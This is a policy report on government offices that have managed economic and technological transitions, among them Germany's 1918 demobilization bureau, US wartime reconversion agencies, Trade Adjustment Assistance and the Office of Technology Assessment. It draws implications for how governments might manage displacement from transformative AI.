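# Government Offices for Managing Economic and Technological Transitions: Their Record and What It Implies for Transformative AI

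## What a transition office is and how to judge one

A transition office is a body that a government sets up, or gives a special mandate, to manage a large economic or technological change, such as the end of a war, a steep cut in tariffs, the collapse of a planned economy or the closing of a region's mines. Germany created a Reich Bureau for Economic Demobilization in November 1918, when it had to find work for some 6 million soldiers and 3 million armaments workers (Barry, *Demobilization*, 2018). The United States ran several such offices in the 1940s, and a German agency, the Treuhandanstalt, took over East Germany's state-owned firms in 1990.

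Artificial intelligence has revived interest in this record. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly much faster. Governments would again have to decide who manages the change and with what authority. Officials, members of Congress, academics and AI companies have already pointed to Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, as a model. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, argues that they have often done so with little reflection on what worked.

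The staff of a transition office assume that things will not go back to how they were, and they have to move people, firms or places into a different arrangement. Once they have done so, the office should have little left to do. Most of what a state does about hardship and risk happens outside such offices. Ordinary welfare pays people because they are poor, sick or old, whatever the cause, and has no planned end. A regulator enforces standing rules on an industry. Crisis managers try to restore the previous situation, by rescuing a bank or by supporting demand until a recession passes.

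In practice, it is not always clear what counts as a transition office. Trade Adjustment Assistance was a programme inside existing agencies, and it lasted sixty years. A tariff commission decided the early cases and the Labor Department the later ones. The programme still belongs with the transition offices because Congress gave those agencies a special mandate.

### Why these losses get separate treatment

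Most rich countries have unemployment insurance, which pays part of a worker's old wage for a limited time. It works well for people who will soon find similar work, but poorly for displaced workers, who lose established jobs because the work itself has moved or ended and may find no similar work nearby.

Equitable Growth describes the losses that call for something more as "significant, concentrated, and persistent". Significant losses are long unemployment, a sharply lower income or a closed business, with harm that spills over to neighbours. Concentrated losses fall on people whom officials can identify by industry, occupation or place. Persistent losses last longer than a short spell between jobs. Equitable Growth adds that losing a job, income and standing in the community harms people in a way that never having had them does not. It also says that governments often act to contain the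 political backlash as well as the material damage.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines displaced workers as people aged 20 or over who lost a job because their plant or company closed or moved, their employer had too little work, or their position or shift disappeared. Its *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who were displaced between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years with the same employer. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again. Of those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

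Losses vary more than the definition suggests. Earlier studies put the average fall in earnings at 15 to 25 percent, lasting for years. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) examined every firm closure in West Germany between 2000 and 2005 and compared each displaced worker with similar workers who had kept their jobs. A minority with catastrophic losses accounted for much of the average. The most common result was a loss of about three months' pay over five years, and roughly a quarter of the workers came out ahead. People with similar backgrounds, from identical roles in the same firm, had opposite results, which their records did little to predict. Officials can easily find a closed plant, but they cannot tell when it closes which workers will need years of help and which will need none. Where a whole region's industry closes at once,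 fewer workers may do well than in these West German closures.

Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic reform, argued in *Structural Adjustment* (2001) that the best way to help people through economic change is usually the tax and benefit system, together with job-search and training schemes open to everyone. These measures treat people in similar circumstances alike, help those in need whatever the cause, and support people instead of an industry. The Commission accepted extra help where a change puts a clear and sizeable burden on a specific group, especially a disadvantaged one, or where workers stay unemployed because they lack information about jobs elsewhere. It was wary of paying groups to drop their opposition to a reform, because other groups would then learn to lobby.

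Equitable Growth is much more supportive of special help, but it too wants that help to supplement a higher floor for every displaced worker. It considers it perverse to give far more to someone who loses a well-paid job to AI than to a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. The two positions differ mainly over how much to add to the general system. The Commission was also writing about reforms that governments choose, such as tariff cuts, which they can phase in to give people time. Governments have much less control over the speed of a technology that private firms develop.

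In this report, compensation means paying people for what they have lost, regardless of what they do next. Adjustment is the move by workers, firms or places into new activity, and adjustment assistance is the income support, training and other help governments use to try to bring it about. Conversion gives a factory, military base or district a new use. Reconversion, a word from the 1940s, is the return of factories, workers and controls from war production to civilian production. Some instruments fit more than one category. Wage insurance, for example, temporarily covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one, so it compensates for a loss, but only people who have already taken a new job can collect it.

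### The jobs and the main cases

Transition offices have done seven kinds of work. Foresight units study possible futures or new technologies for a government or legislature. Coordinating offices settle conflicts between agencies that each handle part of the problem. Others wind down old commitments by settling cancelled contracts and selling surplus goods. Placement offices move people into new work. Compensating offices decide who gets aid. In the American trade programme, the decisive step was certification, an official ruling that a group of workers had lost their jobs for a reason the programme covers. Some offices restructure firms, which they may have to own first, and some convert places to new uses. Together, the best documented cases cover all seven kinds.

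| Office or programme | Country | Years | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reich Bureau for Economic Demobilization | Germany | 1918, with regional bodies until 1922 | Placing people |
| Office of War Mobilization, later Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion | United States | 1943–1946 | Coordination |
| Office of Contract Settlement | United States | From 1944 | Winding down war contracts |
| Surplus property bodies, finally the War Assets Administration | United States | 1944–1949 | Winding down war stocks |
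| Ministry of Labour release scheme | United Kingdom | From 1945 | Placing people |
| Office of Economic Adjustment, now Office of Local Defense Community Cooperation | United States | Since 1961 | Converting places |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | United States | 1962–2022 | Compensating and retraining |
| Office of Technology Assessment | United States | 1972–1995 | Foresight |
| Treuhandanstalt | Germany | 1990–1994 | Restructuring firms |

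The years leave out many changes along the way. According to the National Archives' *Records of the War Assets Administration*, a War Property Administration, a Property Board and a Property Administration were each responsible for American surplus property before the War Assets Administration took over in 1946. Trade Adjustment Assistance closed to new applicants in 2022 but continued to serve workers the Labor Department had already approved.

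### Mandate, powers and structure

An office's mandate is what the law or order creating it tells it to achieve. Mandates often have more than one aim, and an office can meet one while missing another. American politicians wanted Trade Adjustment Assistance to help workers and also to soften resistance to freer trade, so an evaluator who looks only at wages misses the second aim. A vague mandate makes an office hard to judge, because its defenders can always point to some aim it met.

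Transition offices have different kinds of power. Some have directive power, the legal authority to give orders that other government agencies must carry out, as the American war mobilization director did. Others have money to pay out, and a few have ownership, as the Treuhandanstalt had over East German firms. Many can only advise, or have convening power, which is the ability to bring agencies or firms together and ask for action but not order it. The Office of Local Defense Community Cooperation's page *Our Mission* describes work of this last sort, connecting communities near military sites with help from other parts of the federal government. An office may hold several of these powers at once, but a large budget does not make up for missing legal authority if another ministry can refuse.

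Structure covers where the office sits in government, who runs it, how it finds staff and when it ends. An office attached to the president or prime minister has direct access to the person who can settle disputes, but it depends on that person's favour. One inside a ministry inherits the ministry's priorities. Some laws contain a sunset clause, which ends an office or law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

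An office's legal origin also affects how easily it can be closed. The political scientist David Lewis argued that American agencies based in statute are harder to close, because closing them takes legislation and because they gain allies on congressional committees (Lewis 2002, *The Politics of Agency Termination*). Statute does not guarantee survival, however. An act of Congress created the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion in October 1944, and an executive order ended it in December 1946 (National Archives, *Records of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion*).

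### Tests of success

Equitable Growth points out that arguments about Trade Adjustment Assistance have often confused whether the programme reached the people Congress designed it for with whether it helped those who received it. The first question is about the programme's reach, the share of the people harmed by a change whom it helps. Equitable Growth judges that a programme that works for its participants but misses most of the intended group has still failed. That seems right for an office whose task is to manage a whole transition, though abolishing such a programme would take help away from the few people who were getting it.

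A programme's reach, the share of harmed workers it helps, depends on which workers count as harmed. Leaving out people who work for a closed plant's suppliers or in nearby shops makes the reach look larger than it is. Reach also depends on how officials weigh wrongly accepting applicants against wrongly rejecting them. Strict certification keeps out people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but it also turns away people who qualify and cannot prove it.

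An office can offer the right people useful help but reach them too late. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that workers who had little or no joblessness after a mass layoff lost no earnings on average, while those who were out of work for a long time had large and lasting losses. Part of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups, so faster help would not necessarily protect everyone's earnings. Still, the West German evidence shows a similar pattern. The workers who recovered best changed occupation, industry or region immediately, while those who did worst made about as many moves, but later and between less stable jobs.

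Advance notice of a layoff seems to do little on its own to help workers find new jobs. About 45 percent of the long-tenured Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025 had written notice, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no significant difference in reemployment rates between them and those who had none.

The hardest test is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the office or programme. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the civil service's guide to evaluation, treats how officials delivered a policy, what difference it made, and whether the result was worth the money as separate questions. An office can meet every delivery target and make no difference. For example, a placement office might report that two-thirds of its clients have found jobs, but 66.1 percent of long-tenured displaced Americans had work in January 2026, more than three years after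 Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped taking new cases.

People can also blame a policy for harm that came mostly from other causes. Many people in rural Australia blamed the competition reforms of the 1990s for the decline of their towns, but the Productivity Commission concluded that broader economic forces had mattered more in most regions.

Evaluators of programmes that serve individuals can look for a comparison group, though the choice of group can determine the result. Studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance have reached opposite conclusions, from a large net loss to society to a net gain. An office that settles war contracts or sells off a state-owned economy usually has no comparison group, because there is only one office and one transition. Evaluators then have to compare it with another country or an earlier war, or carefully reconstruct what officials would otherwise have done.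 The Productivity Commission conceded that even in hindsight nobody can be sure of the counterfactual.

Germany after 1918 shows that a good result can have several contributors. Unemployment rose briefly and then fell. Barry credits cooperation between unions, employers and the state, of which the demobilization bureau was one part. Barry also notes that the government worsened its deficit by funding production at any cost, and that the settlement pushed women out of jobs. An evaluator who counted only how many returning soldiers had work would have missed both of these harms.

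Reach and help need somewhat different definitions for offices that do not serve workers. A foresight unit reaches its audience when legislators read its work before they decide, and helps if they decide differently as a result. A coordinating office reaches other agencies when they comply with it, and helps if their compliance removes a bottleneck that they would not have removed on their own.

### Why survival is a poor measure

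An office's closure doesn't show that it failed badly, because government agencies often close, despite the common belief that they never do. Lewis found that of 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59 percent, though his article prints 62) had closed by the end of that period. An earlier and much lower count of closures had left out agencies that were both created and closed between its two reference years, 1923 and 1973.

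Lewis traced many of the closures to changes of party control, when opponents who had failed to block an agency won power and closed it. Whether an agency has failed also depends heavily on who is judging it. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which the Eisenhower administration abolished, had angered members of Congress with unwelcome predictions of cotton prices. A forecasting office can be closed because its forecasts are unwelcome. Closure may also change less than it appears to, because another agency usually takes over the work.

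Part of a transition office's task is to close on time. Lewis's data include bodies with a finite job, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress set up to dispose of the assets of failed savings institutions. An office of this kind that outlives its transition may just have found new reasons to exist. An office can also close too early. President Truman abolished the Office of Economic Stabilization, the wartime body for controlling inflation, in September 1945 and re-established it five months later.

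Temporary offices are also harder to evaluate afterwards. The *Magenta Book* advises officials to gather baseline data before a programme starts and to interview recipients while it runs, partly because the body that delivers it may close when the programme ends. Few of the 1940s offices assigned anyone to that work, and much of what historians know about them comes from the files they left behind.

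## Foresight offices and their influence on decisions

A foresight unit has no aid to distribute and no agencies to command, so its influence depends on how its studies are requested, carried out, reviewed and delivered to decision-makers, and on whether those decision-makers have to respond. The best documented foresight unit is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress from 1974 to 1995.

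### How a study passed through the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) with the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, traces the idea to Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee and wanted a way to anticipate the harm new technology could do, especially to the environment. Other members cared more that the president had scientists to call on and Congress had almost none. Critics in industry suspected a plan to regulate inventions and called it "technology arrestment". Some members feared that the office would make policy in their place. The sponsors calmed both groups by promising that it would only supply information to committees. Kunkle argues that this bargain made OTA a service that answered Congress's requests, rather than the independent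 early-warning system Daddario had wanted.

The act limited who could commission a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and ordinary members of Congress could not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a committee chair could request a study, either personally or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's governing board could also start one, as could OTA's director after consulting the board. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, half from each party.

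At first, outside contractors did most of the research and a small staff coordinated them. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the contractors' reports were too technical for congressional staff to use, so OTA's own employees took over the writing and used contractors for material. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from fiscal year 1985 onwards, and OTA's budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. The law required executive agencies to give OTA information on request. The board could issue subpoenas but never did for OTA. When an agency withheld something, Blair and his colleagues went to board members, many of whom chaired committees and could apply pressure themselves.

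Each OTA project had a panel of outside experts and interested parties, chosen to include people who disagreed, and other specialists reviewed the drafts. The final report set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one. Blair says that OTA's first assessment made recommendations, and that the staff soon saw this as a mistake.

OTA sent each finished report to the committee that had asked for it and, in most cases, released it to the public. Committee staff read the reports most closely, and OTA wrote one-page summaries for senators. The act did not require the committee to reply, hold a hearing or explain itself if it ignored the findings.

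OTA published about 750 documents, including background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings, though people often describe them all as studies.

### From report to decision

Blair's best example of influence is OTA's study of competition in the electricity industry. In the 1980s, American nuclear plants were running far over budget, transmission lines were too few, and new ways of generating power were on the way. Most utilities told John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible for energy, that competition would make the system fall apart. OTA concluded that competition was technically workable if the government introduced it carefully. Dingell could then discount the utilities' warning, and competition later spread through much of the industry.

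The other example is the Clean Air Act, which Congress was debating in the late 1980s. After OTA delivered its assessment, its analysts stayed available to both parties on the House and Senate committees. A staff member could ask how a provision would affect a particular state, and OTA would model it. OTA's influence here came less from the report than from its analysts, who could answer questions while members were still bargaining.

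Blair ran OTA's energy programme, so he is an interested witness, and neither story shows what Congress would have done without the studies. Much of the other evidence has the same weaknesses. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired the board at the end, listed laws to which OTA had contributed, including the 1980 Energy Security Act and the Superfund law on toxic waste. He also said in *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995) that one study of climate change had helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. Helping members understand a bill is useful, but it does not meet the test of changing their decisions.

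OTA published a report on tanker safety and oil spills in 1975 and reissued it in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Houghton took the reissue as proof of the report's lasting quality, but it may also mean that the problem was still largely unsolved fifteen years after OTA described it.

### The critics and the defenders

Critics' most common complaint about OTA was that it was slow. Its big studies took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, said that they came out after Congress had written the laws they could have influenced. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary 1995), in the *New York Times*, reported that OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted this sometimes happened. In OTA's defence, Herdman said that the staff gave interim reports and testified while a study was in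 progress. Blair concedes that timing was one of OTA's main difficulties but says that the National Academies, the chartered scientific bodies that also advise the government, had at least as much trouble with it.

OTA might have been on time more often if it had started studies before committees knew they needed them. Its second director, Russell Peterson, tried this in the late 1970s by drawing up a list of priorities for future study. The committee chairs on OTA's board saw that studying these topics would use up staff they wanted for their own requests, and the plan failed. Board members had good reason to put current bills ahead of problems ten years away.

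Critics also accused OTA of duplicating other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed its budget in the House, said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do the same work, though he also called OTA's work invaluable. Defenders replied that other bodies had different jobs. The Research Service mostly summarised what others had published, the auditors looked at how programmes had performed, and the National Academies tried to reach a consensus on what Congress should do. Few of them convened experts on a new question and then set out the choices, as OTA did.

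Events after OTA's closure support its defenders. Congress briefly used the National Academies more, then returned to its earlier level of use. The auditors did not publish a technology assessment until 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020. If other agencies had been doing OTA's work, they should have produced more. Weak demand from Congress could also explain the low number, but that would be a different argument against OTA.

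The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) faced early charges of partisanship. By 1977 board members had their own aides working inside the office, the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking OTA over. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), trust returned only after the board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels.

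The most serious dispute concerned President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 Ash Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote a background paper for OTA in which he doubted that the shield would work. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls that year but accused at least one of its divisions of caring more about discrediting the shield than about balance. OTA's director had three outside analysts review the paper, and they commended it. Heritage replied that all three were already unsympathetic to missile defence.

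Blair, who was there, calls the dispute a technical one. Even if OTA's answers were unbiased, the questions it was asked could still have favored one party. Democrats had controlled the House for forty years, so they chaired every House committee that could send OTA a question. OTA's board, split evenly between the parties, could keep the studies fair, but it did less to balance the choice of subjects.

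### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 after promising to make government smaller, starting with Congress's own agencies. By Blair's estimate, OTA took about 1 percent of the legislative branch's budget. Closing OTA saved little money, but the new majority could then say it had abolished an entire agency. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, lost many more jobs than OTA but survived.

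Blair thinks that OTA's lack of ordinary supporters mattered more than the missile defence reports. About a third of the members were new, and since only committee leaders could commission studies, few of them had reason to know what OTA did. John Gibbons, who directed it for fourteen years, told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The Federation of American Scientists similarly concludes that OTA earned the trust of both parties but too few members ever used it. These explanations come mostly from people who admired OTA, and who may prefer to blame its closure on a lack of supporters rather than a lack of value. But they fit the way the vote went, since the board's members, who knew OTA best, defended it regardless of party. Houghton led the effort in the House, and a proposal to move most of the money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service also failed.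 Kennedy wrote afterwards, in a letter printed in OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), that the office's friends had "lost narrowly on the politics".

OTA closed on September 29, 1995. Congress had stopped funding it but left the 1972 act in force. Lewis's finding that agencies based in statute are harder to close needs a qualification for advisory offices, because Congress has to renew their funding every year and the majority can end them by leaving one line out of a spending bill.

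### Attempts at revival, and what the auditors do now

Because the act is still in force, Congress could reopen OTA just by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget included no money for it. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes much of this failure to a review that Congress had ordered from the nonprofit National Academy of Public Administration. The reviewers advised Congress to strengthen its existing agencies and add a small science adviser's office. They later said that they had not evaluated reopening OTA because Congress had been building up technology assessment at its auditing agency since 2002.

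On October 29, 2026, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and four other representatives, including one Republican, introduced a bill to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment as a Congressional Office of Technology. Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) cites artificial intelligence, fusion energy and biotechnology as the sponsors' main reasons for the bill. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding.

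The two-week rule responds to the complaint that OTA was slow. It would also push the office further toward the short-term work that defeated Peterson's list, since staff who must answer urgent questions have less time for long-term ones. Blair proposes combining quick answers with full studies, and using video calls and shared databases to speed up the work and reach members who don't sit on the main committees.

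The auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), have taken over much of OTA's work. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. GAO says it can answer some requests within 24 hours. Like OTA, it offers policy options. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, describes attackers who use AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack, and suggests larger test environments for AI tools and new rules for adopting them safely.

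GAO also began publishing papers on emerging trends in 2025, the first of them on gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. Brown (2026), GAO's acting head, told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that requests and mandates from Congress account for at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, which leaves little for issues Congress has not yet raised. GAO's budget had been flat since 2024, and Brown expected the workforce in fiscal year 2027 to be about 10 percent smaller than at the end of 2024. A technology team inside a larger agency is harder to abolish than OTA was, but it has to compete for money with audits, GAO's main work. Michael McCord, who served on the 2019 review, said that GAO is built to look backward. Blair thinks that GAO's assessments still lack the peer review and outside expertise that made OTA's strong.

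### The National Resources Planning Board

OTA lasted more than twenty years partly because it avoided recommendations. The National Resources Planning Board, by contrast, made them. It began in 1933 as a small Interior Department body planning public works for the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme against the Depression, and moved into the president's office in 1939. Its head, Frederic Delano, was Roosevelt's uncle, according to the Social Security Administration's *Report of the National Resources Planning Board*.

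The National Resources Planning Board began planning for the return to peace early in the war, and the official history *Postlude to War* counts it among the most aggressive federal agencies in that field. Some high officials, particularly in the military, objected that planning for peace would distract the country from winning the war. On March 10, 1943, Roosevelt sent Congress the board's *National Resources Development Report for 1943*, together with its long study of social insurance, public jobs and relief. The reports proposed measures for the transition to peace and a large, lasting federal role in keeping people employed and insured. Roosevelt told Congress that everyone could agree on the objectives. Congress cut off the board's funds, and the board closed in August.

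Congress was willing to plan for the postwar period. Before the end of 1942 it had promised farmers price support for two years after the war, and in November 1943, three months after the board closed, the Senate set up its own committee on postwar economic policy. *National Resources Planning Board (NRPB)* attributes the closure to rising tension between Congress and the president over wartime and postwar planning. The board's plans were Roosevelt's, and they described a postwar period in which the New Deal would continue and grow, which the conservative majority in Congress did not want. A wartime news summary reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)* lists the board among several New Deal agencies that lost their funding in the same round of cuts. The plans probably gave the board's opponents their best argument, but they might have closed it even without them.

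Another study of the same transition fared much better. Late in 1943 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, asked the financier Bernard Baruch to study reconversion. Baruch and a colleague, John Hancock, reported in early 1944. They concentrated on settling war contracts and industry's other financial problems, and wrote only briefly about workers and returning soldiers. Three executive orders soon put many of their recommendations into effect. Baruch's subject was narrower than the board's, and Byrnes had the authority to act on his advice. The narrower subject also meant that the report gave little attention to some of the hardest questions about jobs.

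### The automation commission of 1964 to 1966

In the early 1960s many Americans blamed machines for the high unemployment that followed the 1960–61 recession. *The Triple Revolution* (1964), a memorandum to President Johnson from the Ad Hoc Committee, a group of academics, writers and activists, argued that automation was breaking the link between work and income and that the government should guarantee everyone an income. The White House replied that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. Johnson established the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress on August 19, 1964.

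The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. Congress had set the commission's questions by law. Members from business, labour and universities supervised the research, and a committee of cabinet secretaries and agency heads advised them. The New York Review of Books counted 24 researchers on the staff and 1,787 pages of appendices.

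The commission rejected the idea that automation was making work scarce. It concluded that technology destroyed particular jobs, but that overall unemployment depended mainly on whether total spending grew fast enough to employ a growing and more productive workforce. Its case was stronger by the time it reported because federal stimulus had already brought unemployment down, as the economist Bill Mitchell points out (*Automation and full employment*).

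Its recommendations were much bolder than that diagnosis might suggest. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort for people a growing economy still left behind, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs. It proposed a minimum family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which pays people who earn less than a set amount instead of taxing them. It also called for a national computerised system to match workers with jobs, and for the continuous study of national goals.

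Congress did not enact the income floor. In 1968 Johnson appointed another commission, this one on income, and its report of November 1969 proposed a universal negative income tax funded and run by the federal government. President Nixon's more limited version passed the House but failed in the Senate. A public jobs programme began in 1971, but as a temporary response to a new recession, and Congress ended its successor in the early 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this the automation commission caused. It had disbanded after reporting, so nobody was left to press its case, and falling unemployment had removed the fear that led Congress to create it.

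### Finland and Singapore

American foresight units have mostly delivered reports that no one was required to answer. In Finland, a reply is part of the procedure. Its parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. The committee's 17 members are all sitting legislators. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's response. This involves politicians on both sides and requires ministers to put a view of the future on record. The committee can also study subjects it chooses, including new technologies. It does not normally handle bills, so its members still have to persuade colleagues elsewhere to legislate on the problems it discusses.

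Singapore's government created the Centre for Strategic Futures in the Prime Minister's Office in 2009, building on scenario planning that its defence ministry had used since the 1980s. The centre's officials look for emerging risks, run scenario exercises with ministries and train other civil servants in the methods. They work close to the people who make decisions and don't need to persuade a legislature each year. But much of their advice is internal, so its influence is hard for outsiders to trace, and officials who serve the prime minister may find it awkward to challenge the government's assumptions.

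Both units have lasted longer than the National Resources Planning Board, and many foreign governments have studied them. But no well-known independent evaluation compares decisions made with their advice to what ministers or legislators would have decided without it. Accounts of their success rely heavily on the people who run or use them, as do most accounts of OTA.

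## Coordinating other agencies: orders, advice and persuasion

A coordinating office needs other agencies to change what they do, but those agencies have their own budgets, supporters and priorities. Three well-documented offices had very different powers to bring about such changes. An American office in the Second World War could give other agencies binding orders. Britain's Ministry of Reconstruction, which prepared for the end of the First World War, could only advise them. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which the United States set up to deal with a computer date fault, had to persuade both agencies and private firms.

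### How one office came to settle disputes for the president

In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board and gave its chairman, Donald Nelson, authority over war procurement and production. Other agencies fought Nelson almost from the start. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of the same official history as *Postlude to War*, explains that the job carried more power than anyone would let Nelson use, because a chairman who could refuse the military's requests for steel would in effect decide what kind of war to fight. Roosevelt also kept appointing separate heads for food, petroleum and manpower, whose powers overlapped with Nelson's. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) adds that Nelson limited his own power by letting the Army and Navy buy their own munitions and by turning down Roosevelt's offer to put the manpower commission under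 him.

A much smaller office did better. In October 1942 Roosevelt persuaded James Byrnes to leave the Supreme Court and run a new Office of Economic Stabilization, which settled disputes between agencies over prices and wages. Byrnes worked from the White House with a handful of assistants. Roosevelt told him, "Your decision is my decision", and agencies soon brought him disputes that had little to do with prices. On May 27, 1943 Roosevelt made this wider role official by creating the Office of War Mobilization, under an executive order that Byrnes had drafted. The order gave Byrnes the power to settle disputes between agencies and to issue directives that they had to carry out.

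Byrnes usually waited for agencies to disagree, heard both sides and decided. He started with a staff of ten, compared with 20,000 at the War Production Board, and relied on the agencies for information. Because his office neither bought nor produced anything, he had no programme of his own to protect. He insisted on knowing what the military was buying, so he told each procurement agency to set up a board to review its purchases, with a member from his own office. He had to tell the Army twice, and the Navy complied only when the president insisted.

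Roosevelt's support made these orders effective. When the Navy tried to bypass Byrnes, Roosevelt sent its memoranda to Byrnes to answer. In January 1945 the Navy asked Roosevelt directly for 84 ships beyond its existing programme. Byrnes advised against most of them, and Roosevelt cut 72, saving $1.5 billion.

This way of working had drawbacks. A Senate subcommittee complained in 1943 that the stabilization office solved problems instead of preventing them, and Byrnes worked the same way in his new job. Agency heads could also end up responsible for policies they had not made. Chester Davis, the food administrator, learned from the radio that the government would subsidise food to bring prices down. He asked to talk to the president about who was making food policy. Byrnes discussed it with Roosevelt instead, and Roosevelt accepted Davis's resignation without seeing him.

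### The Baruch-Hancock report and the 1944 Act

*Report on war and post-war adjustment policies* (Baruch and Hancock, 1944) proposed that this office manage the return to peace. It argued that the agencies that had mobilised the economy should also unwind the mobilisation, and that they should time their cancellations of war contracts to fit the growth of civilian production. This required someone to coordinate the agencies. Acting on the report, Roosevelt made the Office of War Mobilization responsible for policy on cancelled contracts, surplus property and reemployment, and left most of the work to the existing agencies.

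Congress wanted a say as well. Dominion's *From War to Peace* (1944), a New Zealand newspaper report, notes that a rival plan from Senator Walter George had reached the Senate the week before. Congress had given up a great deal of authority during the war and wanted to take it back. The War Mobilization and Reconversion Act of October 3, 1944 kept Roosevelt's arrangement but put it on a legal footing, with a new name, the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion. The U.S. Code's *Title 50.-War, Appendix* prints its terms:

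- **Director.** The president chose the director, the Senate had to confirm the choice, and the term was two years. The director worked "subject to the direction of the President".
- **Orders.** The director could make plans for the transition and issue orders to executive agencies. Each agency had to carry them out quickly and change its own procedures where necessary.
- **Limits.** An order could use only powers that the president or the agencies already had under other laws. If a plan needed more, the director had to ask Congress for legislation.
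- **Disputes.** The director settled disagreements between agencies over transition plans, and had to keep each agency informed of what the others were planning.
- **Information.** Agencies had to supply any report the director needed.
- **Staff.** The director had to use other agencies' staff as far as possible, and could delegate any power to them except the power to give orders.
- **Reports.** Every three months the director had to send the president and both houses of Congress an appraisal of what the agencies were doing.
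- **Closure.** The director had to study which war agencies the government should merge or abolish. The Act itself would expire on June 30, 1947.

The Act also put three bodies under the director's supervision, one each for contract settlement, surplus property and retraining. It gave the director no power over private firms, except through agencies that already had it.

The director's small staff suited his limited legal authority. With few employees he could not run a programme, so the agencies had less reason to fear him as a rival. Byrnes seems to have understood this. His office had been told to study which agencies should be abolished, but Roosevelt had already given that work to the Bureau of the Budget, and in November 1944 Byrnes asked the Bureau to do the study. He also set up a committee in which 28 agencies exchanged their plans for the transition.

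### When to restart civilian production

The hardest dispute came in the summer of 1944, before the Act, while Byrnes was still working under the 1943 order. It was over whether factories could begin making civilian goods before both Germany and Japan had surrendered. Nearly everyone agreed that the government should drop most of its controls on industry once both had surrendered.

Nelson wanted to start returning factories to civilian production early. Munitions output had passed its peak, and he feared that millions of people would lose their jobs at once if every factory had to wait for victory. The Army replied that munitions production was still behind schedule and that workers would leave war plants for safer civilian jobs. Nelson's supporters pointed out that the troops had never run short of supplies. Businesses were split, partly because companies still busy with war orders did not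 want competitors to reach the civilian market first. The War Manpower Commission, which was dealing with a labor shortage, sided with the Army.

In June 1944 Nelson announced a four-part programme. Manufacturers could use aluminium and magnesium for essential civilian products if workers were available, build one working model of any product planned for after the war, and buy tools for civilian production. Under the "Spot Authorization Plan", regional officials could also let individual firms make civilian goods from materials not needed for the war.

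The Army appealed to Byrnes, who suspended the programme while he reviewed it. He then approved nearly all of it, but delayed the Spot Authorization Plan until August 15 and required a local committee to review each application. The committee could approve an application only if the War Manpower Commission certified that workers were available.

One of Nelson's vice chairmen also opposed the programme, and the military took its objections to Roosevelt and demanded Nelson's removal. Roosevelt sent Nelson on a mission to China. Nelson's successor, Julius Krug, kept the programme, and the first factories restarted civilian production under it in September. After the German counterattack in the Ardennes that December, officials almost stopped approving applications, and the programme revived only in the spring of 1945.

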